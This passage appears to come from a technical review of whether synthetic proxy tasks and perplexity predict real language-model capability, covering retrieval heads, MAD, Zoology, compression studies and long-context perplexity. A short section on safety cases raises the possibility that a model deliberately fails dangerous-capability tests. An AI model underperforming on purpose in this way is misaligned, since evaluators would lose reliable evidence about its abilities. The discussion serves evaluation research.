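In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) used longer inputs (32,000 tokens) and varied how realistic the training data was. One task was the same kind of document question answering, another required connecting a chain of three facts, and a third required identifying which two of ten documents supported a given statement. The table shows scores for Llama-3-8B, another small open model, where 1 is perfect.

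| Training data | Document questions | Three-fact questions | Supporting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Symbols only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Most realistic synthetic text | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Best synthetic data for that task | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training on look-up tasks barely helped with document questions, and training on real data worked far better. Zhao and colleagues point out that the earlier study by Xiong and colleagues used shorter inputs and fewer training examples. Distractors may matter too. Zhao and colleagues reached 32,000 tokens by adding paragraphs found by a search system, which tends to return relevant ones, and Xiong and colleagues had seen no significant gain with relevant distractors.

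Realism predicted transfer poorly. Training on the most realistic synthetic text left the model worse at document questions than no training did, but clearly better at the other two tasks than training on bare symbols did.

Training can also help for reasons unrelated to the skill in question. The researchers extended these Llama models' context window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so any training at that length may have helped the models adjust to it.

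A proxy may still measure a capability well even if an intervention raises the proxy score without improving the capability. Heating a thermometer doesn't warm the room, but the thermometer is still a good guide to the room's temperature. Similarly, a model trained on look-up tasks might learn a trick that works only on those tasks, while look-up scores remain informative about models without that training. The failed intervention does show that developers could raise the score without improving the capability, and once they do, the proxy is much less informative.

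### Looking for a shared mechanism

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that the model uses for the synthetic and real tasks. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which draws on its own selection of earlier tokens. Some, called retrieval heads, specialise in finding the relevant passage and copying from it.

To find retrieval heads, the researchers watched the model write out an answer that appeared in its input. A head got credit for a token if, when the model wrote it, the head was attending most strongly to that same token in the original passage. The head's score is the fraction of the answer's tokens it got credit for, averaged over many examples. Any head scoring above zero counted as a retrieval head.

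On three-fact questions, Llama had 129 retrieval heads after training on real data, 112 after training on the best synthetic data and 74 after training on symbols. Its scores on the real task fell in the same order. Most of the heads found after synthetic training also appeared after training on real data, though this overlap was less clear on the other two tasks. In general, the more closely a model's pattern of head scores resembled that of the model trained on real data, the better it did on the real task.

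This is still a correlation, so they intervened on the heads. Disabling retrieval heads hurt performance disproportionately. The researchers also took the model trained on symbols, which scored 0.48 on document questions, and replaced the output of 71 heads with the output of the same heads in the model trained on real data. The score rose to 0.73 when both kinds of training had produced those heads, fell to 0.43 when only training on real data had, and was 0.50 when the heads were picked at random.

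So the synthetic task did engage the right heads, but the model didn't learn to use them as well as it did from real data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the right retrieval heads are necessary for good performance but not sufficient. One explanation they suggest is that training also changes what earlier layers pass to these heads, so that a head that works on symbols receives something unfamiliar when the input is real text. (For synthetic data that already worked well, swapping in the heads did nothing or made things worse.)

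The comparison between real tasks may matter more for anyone designing a memory test. The model used similar heads for the two question-answering tasks, with a similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical patterns. When it had to recognise text that supported a statement, often in different words, the similarity to document questions was only 0.15. People call both finding an answer to copy and recognising relevant evidence "retrieval", but a test of one could miss a failure in the other.

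A mechanism shared by the proxy and the capability gives a reason to expect the proxy to keep working in new conditions, which a correlation doesn't. But checking for a shared mechanism requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't do it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface. The evidence so far comes from two small models, and from attention heads chosen because they copy text. Obeying a prohibition given 100,000 tokens earlier involves no copying, so it's unclear which heads to examine.

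### Why a failure can weigh more than a pass

All of these checks measure how closely a proxy tracks its target. Safety evaluators often need only to show that a model can't do something dangerous. For that, they can test a much simpler skill that the dangerous capability depends on. For example, someone who can't read a map can't plan a route with one, though being able to read a map doesn't make someone good at planning routes.

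Failing a simple test can be much more informative than passing it. For example, suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 30 percent chance of having the dangerous capability. Every model with the capability passes the test, and so do 80 percent of models without it. A pass then raises the probability to only 35 percent, while a failure lowers it to zero.

That probability is zero only if capable models never fail. If 5 percent of them fail, perhaps because of a badly worded prompt, a model that fails still has about a 10 percent chance of being capable. If 20 percent fail, capable and incapable models fail equally often, so a failure doesn't change the evaluator's initial estimate of 30 percent.

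*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out how a developer would make such an argument. A team of mock attackers lists the ways a model could cause unacceptable harm, then designs proxy tasks that any model able to cause harm in those ways would pass. The developer has to show that the model fails the tasks even after training on them, and that it will keep failing as people modify it during deployment.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from computer security. The danger is that a model helps someone with technical skills but no security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a security apprentice could. The proxies are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden string. Some challenges test finding weaknesses and others test exploiting them.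 An attacker needs both skills, so the developer can set this danger aside if the model stays below the apprentice's level on either kind of challenge. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

The argument holds only if the simple skill is necessary, and that is easy to misjudge when there's another way to do the job. A human partner might supply the missing skill. A model that loses track of a long input might keep notes in a file, so its poor score on a recall test would not rule out its carrying out a long harmful project.

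To check whether a simple task tests a skill that is necessary for a dangerous one, evaluators can look for a model that fails the simple task but can still do the dangerous one. A single genuine example shows that the skill is not necessary. Correlation is the wrong tool for this check. If nearly every model passes the simple task, its correlation with the dangerous one may be close to zero, yet the skill could still be necessary. Such a saturated test is useless for ranking models, but the rare model that fails it may lack a skill the dangerous task requires.

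Evaluators also have to get the model to perform as well as it can. Goemans and colleagues recommend giving it tools and training it on examples until further effort yields little. They also suggest setting the threshold for concern low enough to leave a margin, because a government with a private database of vulnerabilities might still get better results from the same model. Evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly on, since the product can ship if the model fails, which is a good reason to have outsiders review the choice of tasks.

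Finally, the model has to be trying to do well on the task. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the leading models could fail on purpose, and they proposed training later models on the task as a safeguard. They acknowledge that this could fail too, for instance if the training examples demonstrate an approach that the model can't learn, but the model has another approach of its own.

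The same logic applies to capabilities that people want. A model that can't find a planted sentence in a fair test is a poor choice for an agent that has to remember a prohibition, but even finding it every time isn't enough to show that the model is suitable.

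## Do small synthetic tasks predict which model designs do well at scale?

Researchers who design new kinds of model can check a proxy quite directly by running small networks on synthetic tasks, training large models of the same designs on text, and seeing whether the same designs perform best both times. Training the large models is expensive, so the checks so far cover few designs.

### The MAD validation

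Poli and colleagues ran the MAD tasks on 21 designs, each with only two blocks of layers. Some designs used a single method to mix information between tokens: attention, Mamba, gated linear attention or Hyena (a gated convolution). Others, called striped hybrids, combined one of the other block types with an attention block. All fixed-state designs had the same amount of memory. The researchers trained each design with six settings, combining three learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) with two levels of weight decay (how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero).

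Hybrids, which combine different types of layers, were 8.1 percent more accurate on average than the other designs. Dividing the memory into separate heads raised accuracy by 2.3 percent. Replacing the ordinary processing layers with a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of several small networks, raised it by 1.7 percent. The pure designs had different strengths, with Mamba best at compression and Hyena at fuzzy recall, which may explain why combining layers helped.

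The researchers then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on a large text collection called the Pile. A design can look bad just because its model was too big or too small for the amount of training it got. To avoid this, the researchers fixed a computing budget, trained models of several sizes within it and fitted a curve to the results. The curve's lowest point is the design's compute-optimal perplexity, the best the design can do at predicting text for that budget.

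Poli and colleagues looked most closely at Hyena, which they had improved in four steps using MAD: adding heads, adding attention layers, and introducing experts first in the processing layers and then in the Hyena layers. Across these versions, the average MAD score was linearly related to compute-optimal perplexity at every budget. The relationship also appeared across different design families, but it was noisier. They show these results in plots and give no correlation coefficient in the text.

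The 500 language models were used to estimate the perplexity of only eight kinds of design, five of which are versions of Hyena, so the test was smaller than it sounds. A random ranking of five designs would have a rank correlation of 0.8 or more with perplexity about one time in 15. Each version of Hyena also builds on the one before, so counting the improvements would have predicted much the same order. The researchers repeated the analysis for Mamba, but with only two designs, the original and a hybrid. The hybrid did better on both measures, so the prediction was correct, but two data points can't show how strong a correlation is.

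The tasks did point towards better designs. The new hybrids had up to 20 percent lower perplexity than the best existing designs at the same computing budget. But earlier work had already favoured both hybrids and mixtures of experts, so it's hard to say how much the tasks added to what was already known.

Scores on the memorisation task were not associated with perplexity at scale. Poli and colleagues think this may be because the designs had nearly the same scores on the task. The amount of training could explain the similar scores. Each network went through its training data 200 times, so each fact appeared about 6,400 times in the baseline setting and about 200 times in the hardest one. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that designs differ in how many facts they store when each fact appears 100 times in training, and that the differences shrink at 1,000. The null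 result is therefore weak evidence about whether storing facts matters at scale.

The ranking at scale also depends on the kind of input. Poli and colleagues trained four designs on input split into single bytes instead of pieces of words, and reported detailed results for DNA sequences. Attention had the worst perplexity at every compute budget, behind even pure Mamba and pure Hyena. Each design gets only one MAD score, so MAD can't predict both this ranking and the one for input split into pieces of words.

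Two blocks are also too few to test some of the choices that matter in a large model, such as how to arrange its layers. The researchers tried 12 arrangements of attention and Hyena layers in a 750-million-parameter model, and perplexity ranged from 9.25 to 9.52. A network with one block of each kind allows only two arrangements.

All these results concern perplexity. Poli and colleagues did not test whether designs that score well on MAD are better at anything users would notice, such as remembering a prohibition over a long session.

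### How much of the gap comes from recall

A correlation between recall scores and perplexity is more convincing if someone can explain how recall affects perplexity, as Arora and colleagues did in *Zoology*. They trained 17 language models of five designs on the same data, and the best gated convolutions had perplexities up to 2.1 points worse than attention. *Zoology* attributes 82 percent of the gap to recall.

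To locate the gap, they split the tokens of a test set into two groups. The recall group contained tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same passage, provided that the pair had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. (A model can complete a common pair such as "of the" without looking back.) This group made up 6.4 percent of tokens. The share of the gap due to recall is

0.064 × (difference in log perplexity on recall tokens) / (difference in log perplexity on all tokens)

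For example, the smaller Hyena model had a perplexity of 5.00 on recall tokens, against 2.16 for attention. The logs of these differ by 0.84. Recall tokens are 6.4 percent of all tokens, so they add 0.054 to the overall difference in log perplexity. On all tokens, the perplexities were 11.60 and 11.01, whose logs differ by 0.052, so recall explains the whole gap. On the remaining tokens, Hyena was slightly better than attention, at 12.28 against 12.45.

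The 82 percent is an average of shares that ranged from about 40 percent, for a convolution without gating, to 100 percent. The shares are also unreliable when the overall gap is small. For the larger Hyena model, the formula gives about 65 percent when applied to the published perplexities, but the paper lists 98.2 percent. The size of the differences on recall tokens is better evidence than the exact percentages. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on those tokens, while a Hyena model 20 times as large had 3.43.

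Arora and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding three attention layers to a simplified gated convolution model. These layers operated only on tokens that had already occurred in the passage. Perplexity fell from 12.90 to 11.06, almost the same as the 11.01 of a full attention model. When the added layers operated on randomly chosen tokens instead, it fell only to 12.13. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing how one model handled repeated tokens removed most of the gap.

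However, the recall task did not predict the gap. The single-query version did not show it, and Arora and colleagues designed the multi-query version after measuring the gap on real text, so that version was partly bound to match it. A fairer test is whether the multi-query version correctly ranks designs that nobody had in mind when building it.

### How training changes the ranking

*Long Range Arena* (2020) introduced a set of synthetic and real tasks for comparing designs on long inputs. In one task, the model computes nested operations on lists of numbers, such as the maximum of a list that contains the minimum of another. In another, it traces a path in an image given as a single row of up to 16,384 pixels. Transformers did badly on these tasks, and researchers used this as a major argument for new designs such as S4, a state-space model.

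Those comparisons mostly used networks that started from random values and learned directly from the correct answers. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) first trained networks to predict hidden or upcoming items in the task's own training inputs, which required no extra data, and then trained them on the answers. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks, in percent.

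| Design | Trained from scratch | With the added stage |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.7 | 81.8 |
| Larger Transformer | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| S4 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

The gap between S4 and the larger Transformer fell from about 12 points to less than one, and the Transformer beat S4 on three of the six tasks. The gains remained when Amos and colleagues gave both training methods the same compute. The added stage helped even on the nested lists, where the numbers are random and a network can rarely work out a missing one, so the stage seems to have given the networks a better starting point rather than knowledge of the content.

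The original *Long Range Arena* scores partly measured how easily a design learns from scratch, which is a poor guide to how it performs in a language model already trained on billions of words. MAD and multi-query recall also train networks from scratch, but the problem may be milder for them because each recall sequence contains many answers to learn from, while a *Long Range Arena* task provides one label for thousands of tokens.

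Recall comparisons can also depend on the learning rate. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained models on multi-query recall and copying in more than 3,000 runs with different learning rates. Attention did well over a wide range of rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates and close to perfect in a narrow range, which the four rates used in *Zoology* could miss. With a finer search, a two-layer Mamba could solve the recall task on sequences much longer than the network's width, although earlier work had suggested that recurrent models need a width about equal to the sequence length. Hyena also improved, but it remained well behind attention in narrow networks.

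The number of layers also mattered. Attention always solved the task with two layers but did no better than guessing with one, while a well-tuned Mamba could solve it with one. Adding a simple convolution to the single attention layer let it solve the task too. Someone who tested single layers would therefore choose Mamba over attention for recall, while someone who tested narrow two-layer networks would probably choose attention.

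These results matter for MAD because Poli and colleagues tried only three learning rates. If the window for a design fell between them, its score would be too low. They suspect that such settings cause some of the noise between families. Designs in the same family probably need similar learning rates, which would help explain why the correlation was stronger within a family.

The measurement at scale has the same weakness, because Poli and colleagues set learning rates by model size and used the same rates for every design. A design that needs an unusual rate could therefore do badly there too. Working only within a narrow range of learning rates is a real drawback for anyone who has to train the model. But it calls for a different remedy from a memory that is too small, and a designer can't tell from a low recall score which problem the model has.

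### Are recall and copying too easy?

Allen-Zhu argues that recall and copying are too shallow for comparing designs. In his experiment on copying 500 tokens, a Transformer with one layer needed a width of at least 128, but one with two layers copied perfectly with a width of 16. Large models have dozens of layers so that they can build on intermediate results, and a task that two narrow layers can solve will not test that ability.

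He sets three further requirements. The model must work out the answer without writing down intermediate steps, because written steps can make up for a weak design. The tasks should use inputs of ordinary length, since performance on longer inputs than those in training varies a lot with chance. They should also test widely useful skills, and leave out jobs such as adding ten-digit numbers, which a model can hand to a calculator. His five tasks are:

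| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links for a given number of steps |
| Brevo | List everything that one item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a workable order |
| Capo | Store facts from made-up biographies, each seen 100 times |
| Mano | Do several steps of arithmetic on small numbers using tables learned in training |
| Lano | Produce sequences that obey an artificial grammar with nested rules |

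For example, in Depo a model might be given the links 7→2, 4→9 and 2→4 in random order and asked what comes two steps after 7, which is 4. A one-step question only requires recalling a pair, so questions with more steps measure how far the model can go beyond that.

The main result concerns Canon layers, Allen-Zhu's name for small components that add to each token's representation a weighted mixture of that token and the three before it. A 12-layer Transformer got almost nothing right on Depo at four steps without Canon layers, but more than half right at eight steps with them. The model with Canon layers reached 16 steps on a version with longer names for the items.

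This component had also distorted the original comparison between designs. Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, two recent fixed-state designs, already contained a small convolution of this kind, while the Transformer and a simpler design called gated linear attention did not. When Allen-Zhu removed the convolution from Mamba2, its scores dropped to about those of gated linear attention. He then gave Canon layers to every design. With them, the Transformers followed chains two to four times as long as the fixed-state designs could, while the fixed-state designs stored about 40 percent more facts. When researchers compare complete designs, they can easily credit the main idea with an effect that comes from a minor component.

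Allen-Zhu also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. Repeating the training with a different random seed changed scores by up to 4 percent on one standard test and 9 percent on another, so many differences between designs were too small to interpret. Several predictions from the synthetic tasks did hold:

- Canon layers raised gated linear attention to the level of Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet.
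- Removing the convolution from Mamba2 lowered it to the level of gated linear attention.
- Canon layers brought Transformers with no built-in information about token positions up to the level of ordinary ones.
- Fixed-state designs were worse than Transformers at retrieving facts, even from short passages.

The predicted differences in reasoning depth did not appear. On questions that required combining two facts about birth years, every model scored between 30 and 36 percent, close to the score expected from guessing among the three years given. Ordinary Transformers performed about equally with and without Canon layers, despite the large difference on Depo. Removing the convolution from Gated DeltaNet ruined its scores on Mano and Lano but hardly affected the model trained on text.

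Allen-Zhu's explanation is that ordinary text contains too few examples of multi-step reasoning for models of this size to learn it. He says his tasks may predict how designs will do when training data improves, and that preliminary results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, show a clear benefit from Canon layers in Transformers. That would be an impressive prediction if others confirmed it. But if any disagreement between the tasks and real training can be attributed to poor training data, it's hard to say what result would count against the tasks.

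His results also partly support the tasks he rejects. After training on text, Transformers and fixed-state designs differed most clearly in retrieving a single fact, which is close to what recall tasks test. Recall may be too easy to show what the best designs can do, but it was hard enough to separate these models.

The restriction to ordinary lengths is poorly suited to studying long-context memory. Allen-Zhu justifies it by saying that systems usually summarise long inputs before reasoning about them, but Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction during that summarising step.

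### Later evidence on MAD's claim

Dubinin and colleagues ran all six MAD tasks and trained language models of about 210 million parameters with the same designs, though they did not set out to test MAD. The designs were established ones and versions of two new recurrent families, BD-LRU and H-LRU. These versions differ in how many parts of the memory, or how many past states, the model combines at each step.

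| Design | Average accuracy on recall, selective copying and compression | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| BD-LRU, 4 | 0.924 | 20.4 |
| LSTM | 0.916 | 31.6 |
| BD-LRU, 8 | 0.915 | 20.5 |
| DeltaProduct | 0.911 | 17.2 |
| BD-LRU, 2 | 0.908 | 19.8 |
| DeltaNet | 0.889 | 16.6 |
| H-LRU, 2 | 0.874 | 19.3 |
| H-LRU, 4 | 0.873 | 19.6 |
| H-LRU, 8 | 0.858 | 20.5 |
| Mamba2 | 0.844 | 18.7 |
| Either new family, 1 | 0.780–0.796 | 20.7 |

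The task scores barely predict perplexity across these 11 designs. The rank correlation is about −0.1, where a positive value would mean that designs with higher task scores tended to have lower perplexity. Excluding the LSTM, which scored near the top on the tasks but was by far the worst language model, raises the correlation only to about 0.1. With so few designs, the 95 percent interval for all 11 runs from roughly −0.67 to 0.52, which is compatible with a moderate relationship but not a strong one.

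The two measures agree better within a family. The four H-LRU versions rank in the same order on both, though two of their task scores differ by only 0.001. For BD-LRU, the rank correlation is 0.4. Poli and colleagues had also found closer agreement within families.

Dubinin and colleagues did not replicate MAD. They used one layer instead of two blocks and compared each design at its best memory size instead of a common one. The averages here also cover only half of the tasks. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. They are also a reason to be very careful about using MAD scores to choose between unrelated designs.

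The synthetic recall task could not distinguish Mamba2 from DeltaNet because both had perfect accuracy. After training on text, DeltaNet got 99 percent of questions right on a test of finding a planted fact, while Mamba2 got 28.5 percent, where guessing would give 25. As with the language models that Lindqvist and Orvieto studied, a design that could learn recall when trained on it did not necessarily learn it from ordinary text.

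Other papers rely on the link without testing it. Okpekpe and Orvieto describe recall and copying as highly correlated with language-modelling performance, but their experiments compare designs only on the synthetic tasks. Dubinin and colleagues cite MAD and *Zoology* as showing that small tasks can assess critical capabilities, although their own results are mixed. Such repeated citations can make the evidence look broader than it is.

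Companies have since built large hybrids of the general type that MAD favoured. Allen-Zhu gives two examples from 2025: Falcon-H1, which combines attention with Mamba2, and Qwen3-Next, which combines it with Gated DeltaNet. These models fit MAD's prediction, but developers also have a practical reason to replace some attention layers with fixed-state layers, which need less memory on long inputs. Better evidence would be a developer's record of how all its candidate designs, including the rejected ones, ranked on small tasks and then at scale.

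Even a proxy that predicted perplexity perfectly could lead a designer to choose the wrong model for some purposes. DeltaNet had the lowest perplexity of the models that Dubinin and colleagues trained, but it scored 33 percent on a two-choice test of spotting faulty anagrams, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The test requires tracking which letters have appeared. The H-LRU version that combines four past states scored 70 percent on it, despite a clearly worse perplexity.

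## Does the ability to compress text measure general capability?

Judging designs by perplexity, as Poli and colleagues did, makes sense only if models that predict text better are also more capable. Some researchers go further and treat prediction as a test of intelligence, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it. (This is compression in the file-saving sense, not MAD's compression task.)

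### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

A good code gives common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. If a model gives a symbol probability p, the ideal code for it is −log₂(p) bits long. Suppose a language has four symbols, and a model gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. The ideal code is then 1 bit long for A, 2 bits for B, and 3 bits each for C and D. If the model's probabilities are right, the code averages 1.75 bits per symbol, less than the 2 bits needed to give all four symbols codes of equal length. If the text uses the four symbols equally often, the same code averages 2.25 bits per symbol, which is longer than the equal-length code because the model's predictions were wrong.

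Arithmetic coding can achieve these lengths. To encode BAD, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the symbols in alphabetical order, giving each a share equal to its probability. B gets the part from 0.5 to 0.75. The encoder divides B's part in the same proportions, and A gets the first half, from 0.5 to 0.625. It then divides A's part, and D gets the last eighth, from 0.609375 to 0.625. Every binary fraction that begins 0.100111 lies in this last interval, so the code is 100111. Its six bits are the 2 for B, 1 for A and 3 for D. The receiver decodes it by running the same model and retracing the steps.

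The same procedure works for a language model, even though its probabilities change after every token. With exact arithmetic, the code for a whole message is less than two bits longer than the ideal length. Training a language model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. Perplexity expresses average bits per token on another scale, so a model that needs 3 bits per token on average has a perplexity of 2³, or 8.

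A compressor can also be used as a predictor. With gzip, for example, one can try each possible next symbol and give higher probability to those that make the compressed file shorter.

### Turning language models into compressors

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, combined existing language models with arithmetic coding and ran them on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, reduced the Wikipedia text to 8.3 percent of its original size, compared with 32.3 percent for gzip. Although its training data was mostly text, it also reduced the images to 48.0 percent and the speech to 21.0 percent. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC managed 58.5 and 30.3 percent. (The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even better figures, 43.4 and 16.4.)

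Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made images and speech larger when used to compress them, sometimes more than doubling their size. Chinchilla, by contrast, could evidently pick up the patterns in unfamiliar data as it processed them, which is some evidence of a general ability.

These figures leave out the model itself, which the receiver needs for decoding. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so counting them makes the "compressed" gigabyte 140 times larger than the original. Researchers who use compression to measure capability usually ignore the model's size, since it becomes negligible over enough data. But when the size isn't counted, a model can compress a text well by having memorised it in training, so the test has to use text that the model hasn't seen.

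### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress text better also do better on benchmarks. They used 31 public models and 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they collected roughly 100 million characters of matching text (web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, respectively). They chose text from the second half of 2023 or shortly before to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They measured compression in bits per character, because models split text into tokens of different lengths.

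Average benchmark score and average bits per character had a Pearson correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean the points lie exactly on a falling line. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95. A line fitted to the points predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba, was close to the line for coding, so the relationship is not limited to pure attention models.

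The overall figure covers at most 19 of the 31 models, because twelve were specialised models that took only the coding or the mathematics benchmarks. Seven of the 19 were versions of Llama, and even if all 19 were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.97 to −0.82. The models also range from 6 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at both compression and benchmarks. With errors of 3.1 points, two models that compress equally well could easily differ by 4 points in average score, so compression can separate weak models from strong ones but is a poor way to choose between close competitors.

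The correlation also depends on the kind of text. It became much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, a test drawn largely from exams and textbooks, the correlation was −0.890 with compression of web pages and −0.930 with compression of textbooks. If compression measured a single general capability, the choice of text should matter less.

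Three Qwen models scored much better in mathematics than their compression predicted. They gave suspiciously high probabilities to the wording of benchmark questions, a sign that they had trained on those questions. Huang and colleagues left these models out of the mathematics fit. DeepSeek's coding models also scored much better than predicted. The researchers suspected that private training data was responsible but had no way to confirm this. Fresh text is easy to collect, so compression could be a simple way to spot benchmark scores that need checking.

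Huang and colleagues call the relationship a universal principle, which is too strong. They tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Developers now often add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This can raise benchmark scores without making the model better at predicting web pages, and might make it worse. A line fitted to base models from 2024 or earlier is therefore a doubtful guide to a reasoning model from 2026. Huang and colleagues suggest comparing a base model's compression with the scores of the finished model built on it. They mention early evidence of such a link in mathematics, but only for Llama models.

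In a newer experiment, even base models got better at predicting text while their benchmark scores fell. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models on the same number of tokens from long books and changed only the context window used in training. Scores on language understanding and general knowledge peaked with windows of about 2,048 tokens, while prediction of text kept improving up to about 8,192. Uzunoglu and colleagues think that training does less to make a model store knowledge in its parameters when the context window holds more text, though the length of the test items also seems to affect which window is best. Their largest model had only 750 million parameters, and Huang and colleagues had limited their claim to well-trained models.

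### Writing the shortest program

A sequence can also be compressed into a program that prints it. The length of the shortest such program is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so a test based on it always leaves room for improvement. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which a model reads a sequence of numbers and must write the shortest program that reproduces it. For example, 22 numbers that rise in threes from 110 to 173 take 176 bits as raw data but 24 bits as one line of a program.

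The researchers used real speech, text and DNA, along with synthetic sequences made by random programs that count, repeat, reverse and interleave. They tested existing models and trained their own, called SeqCoder, on a million synthetic sequences paired with the programs that made them. The table shows the percentage of each model's programs that printed the right sequence.

| Model | Speech (8-bit) | DNA | Text | Synthetic |
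|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 |
| SeqCoder, 1.5 billion parameters | under 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.5 |
| SeqCoder, 8 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 |

The gains on synthetic data almost disappeared on real sequences of 128 bytes. This was partly because the programs in the training data could write out at most 125 arbitrary numbers, so a real sequence with no simple pattern may have been too long for anything SeqCoder had learned. But shorter real sequences were difficult too. The smaller SeqCoder was right on 6.5 percent of 64-byte sequences of processed speech, compared with 86.6 percent of synthetic sequences of the same length. Some learning did transfer at the shortest lengths, where models trained on more synthetic data did better on real sequences.

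GPT-4o's accuracy score on real data mostly measured careful copying. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama, and more than 95 percent of those for real data just wrote the sequence out. On average, the correct programs were longer than a gzip file of the same data, a lack of compression that the accuracy score didn't measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, did about as well as GPT-4o overall.

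SeqCoder compressed synthetic sequences far better than GPT-4o did, but nobody would call it the more capable model. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure but doesn't establish what the compressor has understood. SeqCoder had learned the structure of the programs that generated its training data, which differs from the structure of real speech.

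### Perplexity on long inputs

Huang and colleagues gave every model a window of just 1,900 tokens, so they did not test memory over long inputs. Developers have nevertheless used low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model can handle them. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity rose sharply once an input was too long for a model to handle at all, but below that limit it was less sensitive than a retrieval test to how well the model used its input. Models also ranked differently on perplexity than on tests of retrieval and question answering.

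Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, compared three models with context windows of at least 100,000 tokens. They measured each model's perplexity on 76,000-token inputs from books, then tested whether it could retrieve one of 3,200 made-up facts and answer questions about long documents.

| Model | Log of perplexity (lower is better) | Facts retrieved, percent | Question score, 64,000–128,000 tokens |
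|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 1.878 | 6.5 | 17.49 |
| LongLoRA | 2.002 | 48.5 | 23.19 |
| Yi | 2.069 | 38.0 | 21.26 |

YaRN was the best at predicting text and the worst at both tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that there is no correlation, but three models are too few to show that. Their stronger evidence comes from Llama 2, which predicted each token of the same books from only the previous 4,000 tokens. Its perplexity was 1.935, better than LongLoRA's and Yi's, although the scoring method slightly favoured it. A model without access to most of the input can't retrieve facts from it, so good perplexity on a long text doesn't require long-range memory.

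In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that perplexity is a poor measure of long-context ability because it averages over all tokens. In a retrieval test, they separated the answer tokens from the formulaic words around them. Accuracy was closely related to perplexity on the answer tokens but almost unrelated to perplexity on the other tokens.

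Ordinary text has no marked answers, so they devised a way to find the tokens that matter. A strong reference model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the most recent part:

gain = log P(token | all preceding text) − log P(token | recent text only)

A token is a key token if the reference model gives it a much higher probability with the full text than with only the most recent part, and if that higher probability is itself fairly high. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which uses this method, a key token must be at least 7.4 times as probable with the full text as with roughly the last 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, and must have a probability above 13.5 percent with the full text. LongPPL is a model's perplexity on key tokens alone.

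In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), key tokens made up only 1.42 percent of the tokens in 10,000 government reports. Suppose a model can't use distant text, and this adds 2 to its log loss on every key token. Its average loss rises by only 0.0142 × 2, or about 0.028. If it is better by 0.03 on all the other tokens, perhaps because it is slightly better at grammar, its average loss will still be lower than that of a model that can use distant text. The gap between YaRN and LongLoRA on books was 0.124, over four times as large as that 0.03, so differences in ordinary prediction can easily outweigh a complete inability to use distant text.

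Fang and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of −0.96 between LongPPL and scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. Ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with the same models' scores, so a general skill at predicting text is unlikely to explain the result. They also have better evidence than a correlation, at least for retrieval, because training models to give key tokens more weight raised accuracy on the retrieval test by up to 22 percent.

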